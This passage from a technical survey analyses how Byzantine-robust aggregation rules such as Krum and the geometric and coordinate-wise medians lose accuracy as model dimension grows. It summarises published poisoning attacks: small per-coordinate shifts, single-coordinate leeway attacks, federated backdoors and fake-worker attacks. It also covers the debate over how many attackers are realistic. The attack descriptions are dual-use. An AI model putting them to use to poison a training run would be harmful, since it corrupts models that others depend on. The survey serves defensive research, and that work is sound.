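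Experiments with the trimmed mean showed the same asymmetry. Sixteen workers trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, and four of them sent random vectors. When the workers had similar data, accuracy was 26 per cent with f̂ = 3, 76 per cent with the correct setting of 4, and 74 per cent with f̂ = 7. Random guessing would give 10 per cent. Overestimation did more harm when the workers had very different data, with accuracy falling from 55 per cent at f̂ = 4 to 44 per cent at f̂ = 7. With the same uneven data and no Byzantine workers, raising f̂ from 0 to 7 reduced accuracy from 66 to 43 per cent, because the rule discarded honest workers' values that no other worker could supply.

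## Why the error grows with the number of parameters

Known bounds on the robustness coefficients of Krum and the two medians depend on n and f but not on d. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*, state that the error of most existing methods grows with the number of parameters, as √d. The two claims are compatible because the coefficient multiplies the total variance of the honest gradients, which grows with d. Part of this growth would affect any rule, even without attackers.

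A simple model separates the two parts. Every honest worker sends the true gradient g plus Gaussian noise that is independent across coordinates, with standard deviation σ in each. As in the running example, the true gradient has length 1 and the total spread σ√d is 10.

### Distances become almost equal

The squared distance of an honest gradient from the true gradient g is the sum of a million squared noise terms, each with mean σ², so its mean is dσ² = 100. The individual terms vary a lot, but their variations largely cancel in such a long sum, and its standard deviation is only σ²√(2d), or 0.14. The distance is therefore about 10, with a standard deviation of about 0.007. This means honest gradients lie in a thin shell around g, with practically none near g itself.

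The distance between two honest gradients is just as predictable. It is σ√(2d) = 14.14, give or take 0.01, because their noise vectors are almost perpendicular (the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 0.001). The 30 honest gradients form 435 pairs, and nearly all the distances fall between 14.11 and 14.17.

Because the distances are so concentrated, Krum gains very little by choosing one honest gradient over another. If the model had two parameters, the closest of 39 honest gradients would typically lie about 0.16 total spreads from g, so picking a central gradient would reduce the error substantially. With a million parameters, the closest of the 39 lies about 9.985 from g, compared with about 10 for a random pick, so even choosing the best input would reduce the error by only 0.15 per cent. Any rule that returns one of its inputs, such as Krum or the medoid, therefore errs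 by about σ√d when every worker is honest.

Averaging m honest gradients reduces the error to σ√(d/m), which is 1.6 for all 39 workers and 1.8 for 30. When nobody attacks, the geometric median has about the same error as the average, and the coordinate-wise median has about 25 per cent more, at 2.0.

All these errors contain √d. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) note in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that for Gaussian samples, no estimator can reduce the sampling error below the order of σ√(d/n), even with no corruption. Once the distances have concentrated, Krum's error is larger than that of averaging by a factor of about √n, whatever the model's size.

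Sampling error also does less harm than its length suggests. In the running example, an honest gradient is about 84 degrees from g, but almost all its noise is perpendicular to g. The gradient's component along g is 1, give or take 0.01, so a small enough step still lowers the loss. The noise changes from round to round and partly cancels over time. It forces the server to take smaller steps but does not push training in any particular direction, whereas attackers can push the same way in every round.

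### How far attackers move the geometric median

Suppose the nine attackers all place their vectors on one side of the honest average, in a direction u that they choose without regard to the noise. The balance condition for the geometric median then gives the size of the shift, if we assume that all honest gradients lie at the same distance r from their average and deviate from it perpendicular to u. With a million independent coordinates, both assumptions are very nearly true, and r is about σ√d.

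1. By symmetry, the geometric median z lies on the line that runs from the honest average in direction u. Let t be its distance from the honest average.
2. Each attacker pulls z along u with a force of 1, so together they pull with a force of f.
3. Each honest gradient also pulls with a force of 1, but towards its own position. Seen from z, that position is a distance t back along the line and a distance r to the side. Only the fraction t/√(t² + r²) of the pull acts against the attackers.
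4. The sideways pulls of the honest gradients cancel one another.
5. The remaining forces balance when

(n − f) · t/√(t² + r²) = f, or equivalently t = σ√d · f/√(n(n − 2f)).

In the running example the fraction is 9/√(39 × 21), or 0.31, and the shift is about 3.1.

The dimension enters at step 3. When z is at the honest average, the pulls of the 30 honest workers point entirely sideways and cancel one another. To balance nine attackers, 30 per cent of each honest worker's pull must point backwards, which requires z to move away from the average by 0.31 of the distance r. The noisier the honest gradients are in total, the farther z must move to reach this balance.

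If the attackers choose the direction opposite to g, the component of the output along g falls from 1 to −2.1, and the server steps the wrong way. The shift stays shorter than g only if the total spread is below 3.2, which at σ = 0.01 allows about 100,000 parameters. A model with a million parameters would need batches ten times as large. Xie and colleagues' sufficient condition for the geometric median would require batches about 24,000 times as large, but it covers every attack and every kind of noise with the same variance. Both calculations again assume that the length of g stays fixed as d grows.

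The attackers can cause the full shift by placing their nine vectors slightly more than 3.1 from the honest average, because a vector pulls on the geometric median with the same force from any distance. These vectors are then much closer to the centre than any honest gradient, so a distance limit that removed them would also remove every honest gradient.

*Agnostic Estimation of Mean and Covariance* (Lai, Rao and Vempala, 2016) uses the same balance of forces to prove that the geometric median's error grows with the dimension. The proof takes a Gaussian distribution with no variance in the direction of the attack, replaces a fraction η of it with a single distant point, and shows that the median shifts by at least order η√d. Substituting η for f/n in the formula above gives σ√d · η/√(1 − 2η), which agrees with this result and supplies the constant.

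Their proof works with the whole distribution, as if there were infinitely many workers. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) restates it for finite samples, but requires on the order of d/η² samples, or about 19 million workers here. The earlier calculation can use only 39 workers because it measures the geometric median's shift from the honest average. That average is 1.8 from the true gradient g, in a direction almost perpendicular to u, so the geometric median ends up about √(3.1² + 1.8²), or 3.6, from g.

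### Attackers who look ordinary one at a time

Diakonikolas and Kane point out that a server can safely discard vectors well beyond the shell of honest gradients, but cannot discard vectors at the same distance as the honest ones without losing the honest ones too. If all the attackers place their vectors at distance σ√d in the same direction, each vector looks ordinary, but together they move the plain average by σ√d · f/n, or 2.3 in the running example.

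The same vectors move the geometric median further, by 3.1. In this model, an average with a cut-off for very distant vectors has a smaller error than the geometric median. The main advantage of the geometric median is that it needs no cut-off.

If the nine attackers instead chose nine perpendicular directions, the average would move by only 0.8. Diakonikolas and Kane conclude that a server only has to detect when many outliers push in the same direction, not find every outlier. Pairwise distances are poorly suited to detecting this.

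In experiments, the classical estimators also lose much of their advantage in this regime. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) tested estimators with few samples relative to the dimension. With false points added to Gaussian data, the classical methods had errors similar to the plain average's and noticeably larger than those of the average of the genuine samples. The exception was median of means, which did almost as well as the best newer methods but deteriorated faster as the number of false points rose. When the attacker removed genuine samples instead of adding false ones, no estimator beat the plain average. The geometric median nearly matched it, and the coordinate-wise median was much worse.

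### The coordinate-wise median

The coordinate-wise median accumulates a small error in every coordinate. The median of 39 values is the 20th smallest. If the attackers place their nine values above it, it becomes the 20th smallest of the 30 honest values instead of their middle. For Gaussian noise, that is about 0.38σ above the true value. The same shift in a million coordinates adds up to 0.38σ√d, or 3.8. Lai and colleagues prove a matching upper bound for Gaussian data, showing that with enough samples the squared error is at most a constant times η² times the total variance.

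The harm this does depends on how the true gradient g is spread across the coordinates. The attackers can choose the sign of the shift in each coordinate, but they cannot move the shift from one coordinate to another. If g has the same size in all million coordinates, the output's component along g falls by 3.8. If g has 100 equal coordinates and zeros elsewhere, the component falls by only 0.04, because most of the shift goes into coordinates where g is zero. With the geometric median, the attackers can aim the whole shift against g in either case.

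### What "dimension-free" guarantees leave out

The geometric median's breakdown point does not depend on dimension, but it only shows whether the error stays finite, not how large it can get. *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) states that the geometric median has a dimension-independent robustness guarantee, which is true of the breakdown point.

The bound on the robustness coefficient also does not depend on the number of coordinates, because its proof, which Bolatov and colleagues adapt for their version, uses only distances. *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2026) bounds the distance from the geometric median to the centre of the smallest ball that contains all the honest gradients. Measured in radii of that ball, the bound equals the factor in Chen and colleagues' bound, which is 2.86 in the running example. The paper also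 gives an example in which the distance is 1.0857 radii, so no general guarantee can be tighter than that.

The factor 2.86 is the same for every model, but the radius of the smallest ball grows with the number of parameters, d. Because distances concentrate in high dimension, that radius is about σ√d, where σ is the spread in each coordinate. With σ = 0.01, the guarantee allows an error of about 0.3 at 100 parameters and about 29 at a million.

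| Parameters | Upper bound on the geometric median's κ* | Error of one honest gradient | Error of the average of 39 honest gradients | Shift of the geometric median by 9 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.16 | 0.1 | 0.016 | 0.031 |
| 10,000 | 8.16 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 8.16 | 10 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 8.16 | 316 | 51 | 99 |

Gaucher and colleagues write that the usual definition of robustness "obfuscates" the dependence on dimension. They point out that the lower limit on the training error comes from examples with a single parameter, so a rule can match that limit and still have an error that grows with d. The worst cases that Bareilles and colleagues construct for Krum and Multi-Krum also lie on a single line.

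### Total variance and the largest directional variance

A stricter definition replaces the total variance with the largest variance in any single direction. For a unit vector v, the variance of the honest gradients along v is the mean of ⟨Vᵢ − V̄_S, v⟩², where V̄_S is their average. The largest directional variance is the maximum of this over all v, which equals the top eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. The total variance is the trace of that matrix, the sum of all its eigenvalues.

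In the seven-gradient example, the five honest gradients have a variance of 0.020 along the first axis and 0.018 along the second, with no correlation between the two. The largest variance in any direction is therefore 0.020, and the total variance is 0.038. This difference hardly matters with two parameters. In the running example, the noise has a variance of σ² = 0.0001 in every direction, but its total variance is 100.

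*On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning* (2023) requires a rule to satisfy

‖F(V₁, …, Vₙ) − V̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (largest directional variance of S)

for every group S of n − f vectors. A rule that satisfies the older definition also satisfies this one, but its coefficient may have to be d times as large. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (2025) concludes that the trimmed mean and the median carry this extra factor of d. Since the definition concerns squared errors, the factor for the error itself is √d.

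Gaucher and colleagues give a smaller gain, up to a factor of √d in the squared error, because they compare the largest directional variance with the Frobenius norm of the covariance matrix (the square root of the sum of the squared eigenvalues). When the noise is equal in all directions, that norm is σ²√d, whereas the total variance in the older definition is σ²d. The total variance is the relevant comparison here, and it gives a factor of d.

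### The smallest possible error

Attackers can always cause some error, however good the rule. Lai and colleagues show this with two Gaussian distributions whose means are slightly apart. If the honest gradients come from the first, the attackers send vectors from the region where the second is denser. If the honest gradients come from the second, they do the reverse. With the right distance between the means, the server sees exactly the same mixture in both cases. Any answer must then be wrong by at least half that distance in one of them, which is at least

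σ · η/(1 − η).

For nine attackers among 39, this is 0.3σ, or 0.003. It does not depend on the number of parameters because the two distributions differ in only one direction.

With enough samples, an error of order ησ is achievable for Gaussian noise in any dimension, and efficient algorithms have come close to it since 2016. If we assume only that the variance in each direction is at most σ², the best achievable error is of order σ√η. This is because a fraction η of the honest values could lie at a distance σ/√η from the rest, which would move the true mean by σ√η, and the server could not distinguish these values from false ones.

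Papers give different formulas for the same rules depending on which of these two assumptions they make. Diakonikolas and Kane give the error of the two medians on Gaussian data with σ = 1 as η√d. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023) allows any distribution with bounded variance and gives √(ηd) times the square root of the largest directional variance. Removing the factor √d from either formula gives the best possible order of error under that assumption.

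Choudhary and colleagues add that √d is several orders of magnitude for a network with a million parameters. In the running example, the geometric median's shift of 3.1 is about a thousand times the minimum of 0.003, which seems to match that factor, although an error of 0.003 cannot be reached with 39 workers.

### Why few workers limit the loss

If the server could identify the 30 honest workers and average only their gradients, its error would still be 1.8. The geometric median's error under the attack described above is 3.6, so identifying every attacker would only halve the total error.

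The guarantees show the same limit. The deviations of m gradients from their own average add up to zero, so the last one follows from the other m − 1. Together they span at most m − 1 perpendicular directions, and the gradients have no variance in any direction perpendicular to all of these. (The covariance matrix has rank at most m − 1.) At least one of these directions must hold 1/(m − 1) of the total variance or more, and therefore

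total variance ≤ (m − 1) · largest directional variance.

With 30 honest workers, the ratio of the two measures of variance is at most 29, regardless of the number of parameters. Replacing one measure with the other can therefore improve an error guarantee by a factor of at most √29, or about 5.4.

In the noise model, the ratio comes close to this maximum. The noise vectors of the 30 honest workers are almost perpendicular to one another. Each worker's gradient deviates by about 10 along its own noise vector, and the other workers' gradients hardly deviate in that direction, so the sample variance there is about 100/30, or 3.3. The noise distribution itself has a variance of only 0.0001 in every direction.

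No rule can have a coefficient below f/(n − 2f), or 0.43, under either definition, because the example that establishes this limit lies on a line, where the two measures of variance are equal. A rule that attained 0.43 would guarantee an error of at most 6.4 from the honest average if the coefficient applied to the total variance, or 1.2 if it applied to the largest directional variance. Even in the second case, the error could still be longer than the true gradient.

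The same effect appears in the convergence theorems of the 2023 paper that introduced the stricter definition and the 2025 paper that adopted it. Both papers add Gaussian privacy noise to each coordinate, and both theorems multiply the variance of this noise by 1 + d/(n − f), which is about 33,000 in the running example. The 2025 paper also calculates that replacing its own rule with a trimmed mean makes the error due to privacy noise n times as large. The general comparison of the two definitions would have allowed a factor of d.

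The full factor of √d appears only when the honest workers far outnumber the parameters. The next table keeps the share of Byzantine workers at 23 per cent and the number of parameters at a million. Its last column gives the square root of the ratio between the two variances, using the standard random-matrix result that the largest directional variance of m noisy gradients is about σ²(1 + √(d/m))².

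| Workers | Byzantine workers | Sampling error of the honest average | Shift of the geometric median | Largest gain from the stricter guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 9 | 1.8 | 3.1 | 5.4 times |
| 390 | 90 | 0.58 | 3.1 | 17 times |
| 3,900 | 900 | 0.18 | 3.1 | 52 times |
| 3,900,000 | 900,000 | 0.006 | 3.1 | 630 times |

Robust statistics usually deals with the case in the last row, because its samples are data points, and there can be very many of them. In distributed training the samples are workers, and a model with a million parameters is rarely trained on a million workers.

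Real noise is also spread less evenly across directions than in the model. If the same total variance of 100 lay in only ten directions, the largest directional variance would be at least 10, and the stricter guarantee could reduce the error by a factor of at most √10, even with millions of workers. Tripathi and colleagues base their defence on the premise that the combined honest updates from successive rounds stay close to a low-dimensional space. To the extent that the differences between workers also stay close to such a space, the problem is less severe than one would expect from the number of parameters.

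Sampling error (the table's third column) is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of honest workers, but the attackers' contribution (the fourth column) stays at 3.1 as long as their share of the workers is constant. Adding workers reduces this contribution only if it lowers the attackers' share. With nine attackers among 390 workers, the contribution would be 0.24. Larger batches reduce both errors, since both are proportional to σ.

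## How much a harmful gradient can deviate and still be selected

Krum returns one of the submitted gradients unaltered, so if it picks a Byzantine one, that gradient's full deviation enters the update. A rule's leeway is the largest deviation a Byzantine gradient can have while the rule still selects it. El Mhamdi and colleagues argued in 2018 that the leeway of Krum, the medoid and Brute grows at least as fast as √d, where d is the dimension of the gradient, and that attackers can use this leeway to make training converge to a useless model.

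### Small errors everywhere or one huge error

In the running example, a vector that matches the true gradient except for an error of 10 in one coordinate has the same Euclidean distance from the true gradient as an honest gradient does, even though that error is 1,000 times the ordinary noise in the coordinate.

Honest noise partly cancels over the rounds, and El Mhamdi and colleagues add that it often helps descent leave poor local minima. But if attackers put their error in the same coordinate every round, with the same sign, one parameter moves far outside the range that honest training would give it.

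None of this contradicts Krum's convergence theorem, which guarantees at most that training reaches a point where the gradient is close to zero. The loss of a neural network has many such points. Without attackers, most of them are about equally good, so convergence is usually enough. But attackers can push the parameters into a region that honest training rarely visits, where training may then converge to a bad model.

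### Krum's leeway in the noise model

Suppose again that each honest gradient is the true gradient g plus independent Gaussian noise with a total spread of σ√d, and that the f Byzantine workers all send the same vector, at a distance γ from g.

1. The squared distance between two honest gradients is about 2dσ², because both are noisy.
2. The squared distance from the Byzantine vector to an honest gradient is about dσ² + γ², because the honest noise is almost perpendicular to the deviation.
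3. The n − f − 2 nearest neighbours of a Byzantine gradient include the other f − 1 Byzantine ones, at distance zero. The remaining n − 2f − 1 are honest, so its Krum score is (n − 2f − 1)(dσ² + γ²).
4. If γ is larger than σ√d, honest gradients are closer to one another than to the Byzantine vector. Their neighbours are then all honest, and each has a score of (n − f − 2) · 2dσ².
5. Krum selects the Byzantine vector as long as its score is the lower one, which means that

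γ < σ√d · √((n − 3)/(n − 2f − 1)).

With 9 Byzantine workers among 39, the Byzantine score is 20 × (100 + γ²) and the honest score is 28 × 200 = 5,600. The two scores are equal when γ is about 13.4, so the leeway is 13.4, or about 1,340σ if the whole deviation lies in one coordinate. With 18 Byzantine workers, the most that Krum allows, the leeway in one coordinate is about 4,240σ. When n = 2f + 3, the leeway is σ√(fd).

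The Byzantine vector contains no noise of its own, so even a single attacker can deviate by a full total spread before its vector is as far from the honest gradients as they are from one another. Colluding attackers can deviate further because each of their vectors also has f − 1 neighbours at distance zero. The second square root in the formula accounts for this effect and equals 1 for a single attacker.

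El Mhamdi and colleagues use a rougher approximation to get the same order, √(fd), for Krum at n = 2f + 3. For the medoid, they find f√d. The table shows the largest shift in one coordinate of each rule's output when the Byzantine gradients coincide. It applies the noise model to all three rules, with 39 workers and a million parameters.

| Byzantine workers | Krum | Medoid | Brute |
|---|---|---|---|
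| 1 | 1,000σ | 1,000σ | 26σ |
| 9 | 1,340σ | 1,680σ | 300σ |
| 18 | 4,240σ | 9,370σ | 860σ |

Brute accepts a Byzantine gradient that deviates by up to about 1,000σ in every row, but it averages the n − f gradients it selects, so with nine attackers only 9/30 of the deviation reaches the output.

These shifts are consistent with the proved guarantees. With nine attackers, the robustness coefficient limits Krum's typical error to about 3.0 total spreads, and a harmful gradient can deviate by only 1.34 total spreads and still be selected. But that deviation is 13.4 times the length of the true gradient, while the same attackers could move the geometric median by only 3.1 times that length. Larger batches reduce σ, and the possible deviation shrinks in proportion.

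Step 2 assumes that the attackers know g. They could use the average of the honest gradients instead, if they can read it, but El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that an unbiased estimate computed by the attackers themselves is enough. If nine attackers average nine honestly computed gradients, the noise left in that average reduces the deviation they can add only from 1,340σ to about 1,300σ. A lone attacker with one ordinary mini-batch can add almost no deviation, because its estimate is already as noisy as any honest gradient.

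### Changing the norm

Instead of Euclidean distance, a server could use the p-norm of the difference between two gradients, which is the p-th root of the sum of the absolute coordinate differences, each raised to the power p. Euclidean distance is the case p = 2. According to El Mhamdi and colleagues, the leeway in one coordinate grows like the p-th root of d, the number of parameters. For a million parameters, that root is 1,000 when p = 2, about 32 when p = 4 and 10 when p = 6. A high enough p therefore prevents a huge error in a single coordinate.

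A higher p gives less weight to all but the largest differences. In the limit of infinite p, the distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, and smaller differences have no effect. In the noise model, two honest gradients differ by about 7σ in the coordinate where they disagree most, while a noiseless vector at g differs from an honest gradient by at most about 5σ in any coordinate. Attackers could therefore shift all million coordinates of that vector by about 2σ, and it would still look no more distant than an honest worker's gradient. The shift would have a Euclidean length of about 20, more than Krum's ordinary leeway of 13.4.

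El Mhamdi and colleagues tested the infinite-norm case on the MNIST digits, with an attack that changed every coordinate for 50 rounds. The models trained with Krum, the medoid and Brute all became ineffective and had not recovered after 1,000 rounds.

### The 2018 experiments

The main experiments used the Euclidean norm. In each round, every Byzantine worker sent the average of the honest gradients, with one coordinate shifted as far as it could be with the gradient still selected. The baseline model was trained on the unaltered average. The paper calls each round an epoch, although a round is only one update.

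| Data and model | Rule | Honest and Byzantine workers | Batch size | Result after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, about 80,000 parameters | Krum | 30 and 27 | 83 | ineffective model |
| | Medoid | 30 and 27 | 83 | ineffective model |
| | Brute | 6 and 5 | 256 | little lasting harm |
| CIFAR-10, about 1,000,000 parameters | Krum | 21 and 18 | 128 | accuracy 33 per cent lower |
| | Medoid | 21 and 18 | 128 | no useful model |
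| | Brute | 6 and 5 | 256 | accuracy preserved |

On MNIST the attackers stopped after round 50 and all the gradients were honest from then on, but under Krum and the medoid the model did not recover in the remaining 950 rounds. Training included a small penalty on large parameters, which pulls a displaced parameter back towards zero, but at the strength used it would have undone less than a fifth of the displacement in that time. On CIFAR-10 the attack continued throughout training.

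The attack's success depended heavily on the learning rate, the paper's term for the step size. In another MNIST test, with the 30 honest and 9 Byzantine workers of the running example, Krum and the medoid failed at an initial learning rate of 1. At 0.2 they withstood the attack, but training became so slow that El Mhamdi and colleagues call it useless. In the CIFAR-10 test with 18 Byzantine workers, raising the initial rate from 0.1 to 0.5 made all three rules fail, including Brute. A parameter moves by the learning rate times the error in its coordinate, so a higher rate moves it farther before honest gradients can counteract the error.

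The results show that leeway can ruin a model, but they are weaker evidence about the effect of the number of parameters, so the growth with √d rests on the calculation. The two networks differ in size by a factor of about 12, but also in data, architecture, learning rate, batch size and length of attack. Nobody trained networks of several sizes on the same task with the rest held constant. In the noise model, Krum's leeway in one coordinate is about 1,470σ for the MNIST network and 4,240σ for the CIFAR-10 network, yet the smaller MNIST network was damaged more, probably because its learning rate was ten times as high.

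Brute's survival is also hard to interpret because it ran with 11 workers, as its search is too slow for 39 or 57, and with batches two or three times as large as Krum's. Larger batches reduce noise, which gives attackers less room to deviate. The noise model predicts that attackers could move Krum's output about 11 times as far as Brute's on MNIST and 7 times as far on CIFAR-10. With equal batches and 11 workers for both rules, four of them Byzantine, the predicted factor would have been 3.5. Brute is probably more robust than Krum, but by less than the experiments suggest.

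The main tests also used as many attackers as Krum permits, 27 of 57 workers and 18 of 39, since Krum needs at least 2f + 3 workers to tolerate f attackers. Krum still failed with nine attackers at the higher learning rate, which partly addresses this objection. However, El Mhamdi and colleagues also state that a single Byzantine worker can cause training under any of the known rules to produce an ineffective model, and none of these experiments used only one attacker.

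### A small shift in every coordinate

The derivation of Krum's leeway limits the length of the deviation but not its direction, so an attacker who can shift one coordinate by 1,340σ can instead shift each of a million coordinates by 1.34σ. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) studied this spread-out attack in *A Little Is Enough*. Earlier attacks and defences had assumed that doing harm requires a large change to at least one parameter.

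If a harmful gradient differs from the true gradient by zσ in every coordinate, its distance from an honest gradient is about σ√d · √(1 + z²), while two honest gradients are about σ√d · √2 apart. For any z below 1, the harmful gradient is therefore closer to the honest ones than they are to each other. If Krum selects it, the output is zσ√d away from the true gradient.

In the running example, z = 0.5 puts the false gradient 11.2 from each honest one, while two honest gradients are 14.1 apart. Checking single coordinates would not expose the false gradient either, since about 62 per cent of honest values lie farther than 0.5σ from the true value. But across all coordinates, the shifts add up to a length of 5. If the true gradient is spread evenly, each of its coordinates is 0.001 in size, so a shift of 0.005 is enough to reverse every sign.

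Baruch and colleagues used 51 workers to train the same two network designs as the 2018 study. Their attackers used only the corrupted workers' data to estimate the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate, and they sent the same vector whichever rule the server used.

To measure the harm from such a shift, the researchers first applied it to every worker and averaged the results. A shift of one standard deviation reduced the best accuracy from 96.1 to 82.4 per cent on MNIST and from 59.6 to 20.9 per cent on CIFAR-10. They attribute the smaller drop on MNIST to the easier task. Honest workers agree sooner on easy digits, so σ is smaller and the same z produces a smaller shift.

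With 20 per cent of the workers corrupt and a shift of 1σ, Krum's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 66 per cent. This fall must be relative, because accuracy started below 60 per cent, so the final accuracy was about 20 per cent. That is close to the 20.9 per cent reached when every worker was corrupt, as one would expect if Krum chose a false vector in almost every round. With 5 per cent of the workers corrupt (two or three workers), accuracy still fell by 33 per cent. The noise model predicts this sensitivity, because even one well-informed attacker can shift each coordinate by up to 1σ and still be selected.

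Krum also did worst on MNIST, with 12 corrupt workers and a shift of 1.5σ. Under the noise model, Krum would select a shifted gradient in that case only up to 1.36σ, so the model is not exact for real gradients.

Plain averaging did best in both tests because it dilutes the false vectors. On MNIST, the 12 attackers moved the average by only 0.24 × 1.5σ, or 0.36σ per coordinate. On CIFAR-10, averaging lost 28 per cent, while a variant of the trimmed mean lost 45 per cent. Baruch and colleagues do not recommend averaging, since one enormous vector would still ruin it, but the result shows that a robust rule can do more harm than plain averaging under an attack suited to it.

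The leeway also allows backdoors, which make a model give a chosen answer whenever a certain pattern appears in the input. With 12 corrupt workers and a range of 0.2σ per coordinate, the CIFAR-10 model trained with Krum misclassified 95 per cent of the images that carried the pattern, while its accuracy on ordinary images was 52.5 per cent. With averaging, those figures were 7 and 59 per cent. Averaging did not have this advantage in another MNIST test with a wider range, where the backdoor worked every time.

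In *Cronus*, a separate group, Chang, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2019), reproduced Krum's weakness with far more attackers. They used close to the largest number that each rule is claimed to withstand.

| Data | Honest and Byzantine workers | Krum's accuracy without attack | Under the strongest attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 32 and 29 | 89.6 | 16.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16 and 13 | 84.5 | 18.0 |
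| Purchase (shopping records) | 16 and 13 | 72.1 | 49.6 |
| MNIST | 28 and 25 | 93.3 | 89.9 |

The small shift was the strongest attack on the first three datasets. On MNIST it did less damage than false labels, which caused a drop of only about three points. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the simplicity of the task. They identify high dimension as the root cause of the other failures, but like the earlier studies, they did not vary the number of parameters on its own.

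Surveys now treat the small shift as a standard test. In *SoK*, a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) group it with attacks that imitate the statistics of honest updates. They consider these harder to detect than early attacks such as random noise and reversed gradients, which Krum, Multi-Krum and the medians handle well. They also list it among the omniscient attacks, in which the attacker knows the honest workers' updates, although the attacker in the 2019 experiments did not.

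In a later attack from the same survey, the only constraint is that the false gradient lies no farther from any honest gradient than the two most distant honest gradients lie from each other. In the noise model, this constraint permits a deviation of about one total spread, regardless of which rule the server uses.

### How many attackers to expect

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that attacks like those that broke Krum in the *Cronus* experiments hardly threaten systems in actual use. It observes that research on attacks and defences typically assumes that 20 to 50 per cent of workers are malicious. Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control about 250 million phones to reach 25 per cent.

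They estimate that an attacker who must break into devices to send false updates could control at most about 0.01 per cent of them, while one who only tampers with the data on the devices might reach 0.1 per cent. At about 25 dollars a phone, 0.01 per cent of a billion phones would cost 2.5 million dollars, and 25 per cent would cost more than 6 billion. The attacker would also have to evade malware detection and keep up with changes to the app. Anyone with that much access could make money more directly, for example by stealing passwords. An insider at the app's maker might control more than 10 per cent of devices, but would probably control the server too, in which case no aggregation rule would help.

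Each round of the experiments used 25 to 50 workers drawn from a population of 1,000 to 34,000. With 1 per cent malicious workers, attacks on Multi-Krum, the trimmed mean and a simple limit on the length of updates reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1 per cent malicious workers, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean lost no accuracy.

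Even with plain averaging, models trained reasonably well when a realistic share of workers sent false updates. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.6 to 82.9 per cent when that share was 0.01 per cent. The effect on a second dataset, of handwritten characters, is less clear, because the paper reports a loss of 10 points in its introduction but about 2 points in its results.

Sampling explains most of this, and Krum's distances explain much less. If a server draws 50 workers and 0.01 per cent of the population is malicious, only about one round in 200 contains an attacker. In the noise model, a single attacker who knows the true gradient well can still deviate by one total spread in the round it joins, and Krum would pass on the whole deviation. A smaller share of attackers makes such rounds rarer but does not reduce the damage in each one. Under Multi-Krum, the damage in such a round is also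 small, because a single false gradient has little weight in the average.

A length limit works for a similar reason. If the server shortens every update in the running example to at most 10, the nine attackers can still move the average by 2.3, as calculated earlier. If attackers are only 0.01 per cent of the workers, they move it by just 0.001 on average over many rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that such a limit, which takes no more computation than an average, is enough for production systems. With 10 per cent of workers malicious, it did about as well as the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 and better on the handwritten characters.

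They also found that Krum greatly reduces accuracy when nobody attacks. With 1,000 workers holding different kinds of CIFAR-10 data, its accuracy was 46.9 per cent, compared with 86.6 for averaging, 86.2 for Multi-Krum and 84.6 for an approximate geometric median. That loss of about 40 points is ten times the loss that the realistic attack caused with plain averaging.

*MPAF* (Cao and Gong, 2022) replied that attackers can add fake workers instead of breaking into real ones. Free software can imitate many phones on one computer, all under the attacker's complete control. These fake workers have no real data and see only the model the server sends out, but they can all pull it towards the same bad model in every round. In one experiment on shopping records, with 10 per cent of the workers fake, the accuracy of a model trained with the trimmed mean fell by 32 per cent, even though the server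 knew how many fake workers there were.

Cao and Gong also reject the argument from sampling, because security concerns the worst case. Even if the server is unlikely to sample an attacker near the end of training, one who is sampled then can spoil the final model. This is a fair objection to calling averaging robust, but a less persuasive reason for resource-intensive defences, since a server can test the final model and return to an earlier copy.

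Shejwalkar and colleagues assumed that there were no fake workers. They argued that a company that lets somebody run millions of fake accounts should improve its device checks before adopting federated learning. Whether companies can do so is an empirical question. Farhadkhani and colleagues mention that Facebook reported removing around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. Fake accounts are therefore easy to create, but a large company can also detect many of them.

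*Fake or Compromised?* (2024) treats attackers who use fake workers and attackers who compromise real devices as two ends of a spectrum. Its hybrid attacker breaks into a few real devices, uses a generative model to produce more data like theirs, and gives that data to many fake workers. This removes the main handicap of fake workers, which is that they lack information about what honest updates look like, and it takes much less effort than breaking into thousands of phones.

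Another reply concerns attackers who only supply data. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved an equivalence between false gradients and false data, but their proof does not cover neural networks. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi (2024) constructed false training examples that imitate the effect of malicious gradients on neural networks. In a worst-case setting, making as little as 1 per cent of the training examples false reduced a model to random guessing. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (2024) defends the Byzantine model by showing theoretically that the best rules designed for it also give optimal protection against false data. That result covers only attacks that try to raise the overall error, not backdoors.

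Much of the disagreement arises because each side has a different kind of system in mind. The estimate of 0.01 per cent applies to systems with millions of phones, from which the server samples a few. When 39 machines all take part in every round, a single bad one is 2.6 per cent of the total, and sampling offers no protection. Shejwalkar and colleagues also consider false updates unlikely in small federations, because the members are organisations such as banks and hospitals, which are bound by contract and use professionally maintained software. Neither argument covers training runs that anyone on the internet can join, where an attacker can enter as many workers as the admission rules allow.

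## Repairs that keep the distance-based rules

The deviation that Krum allows is proportional to the spread of the honest gradients, and an attacker can put all of it into one coordinate. Several repairs keep Krum or a median but change the inputs or add a step afterward. Bulyan limits the deviation in each coordinate separately. Worker momentum and mixing reduce the spread before the server applies the rule. More recent methods apply Krum to one layer at a time or to a compressed version of each gradient.

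### Bulyan

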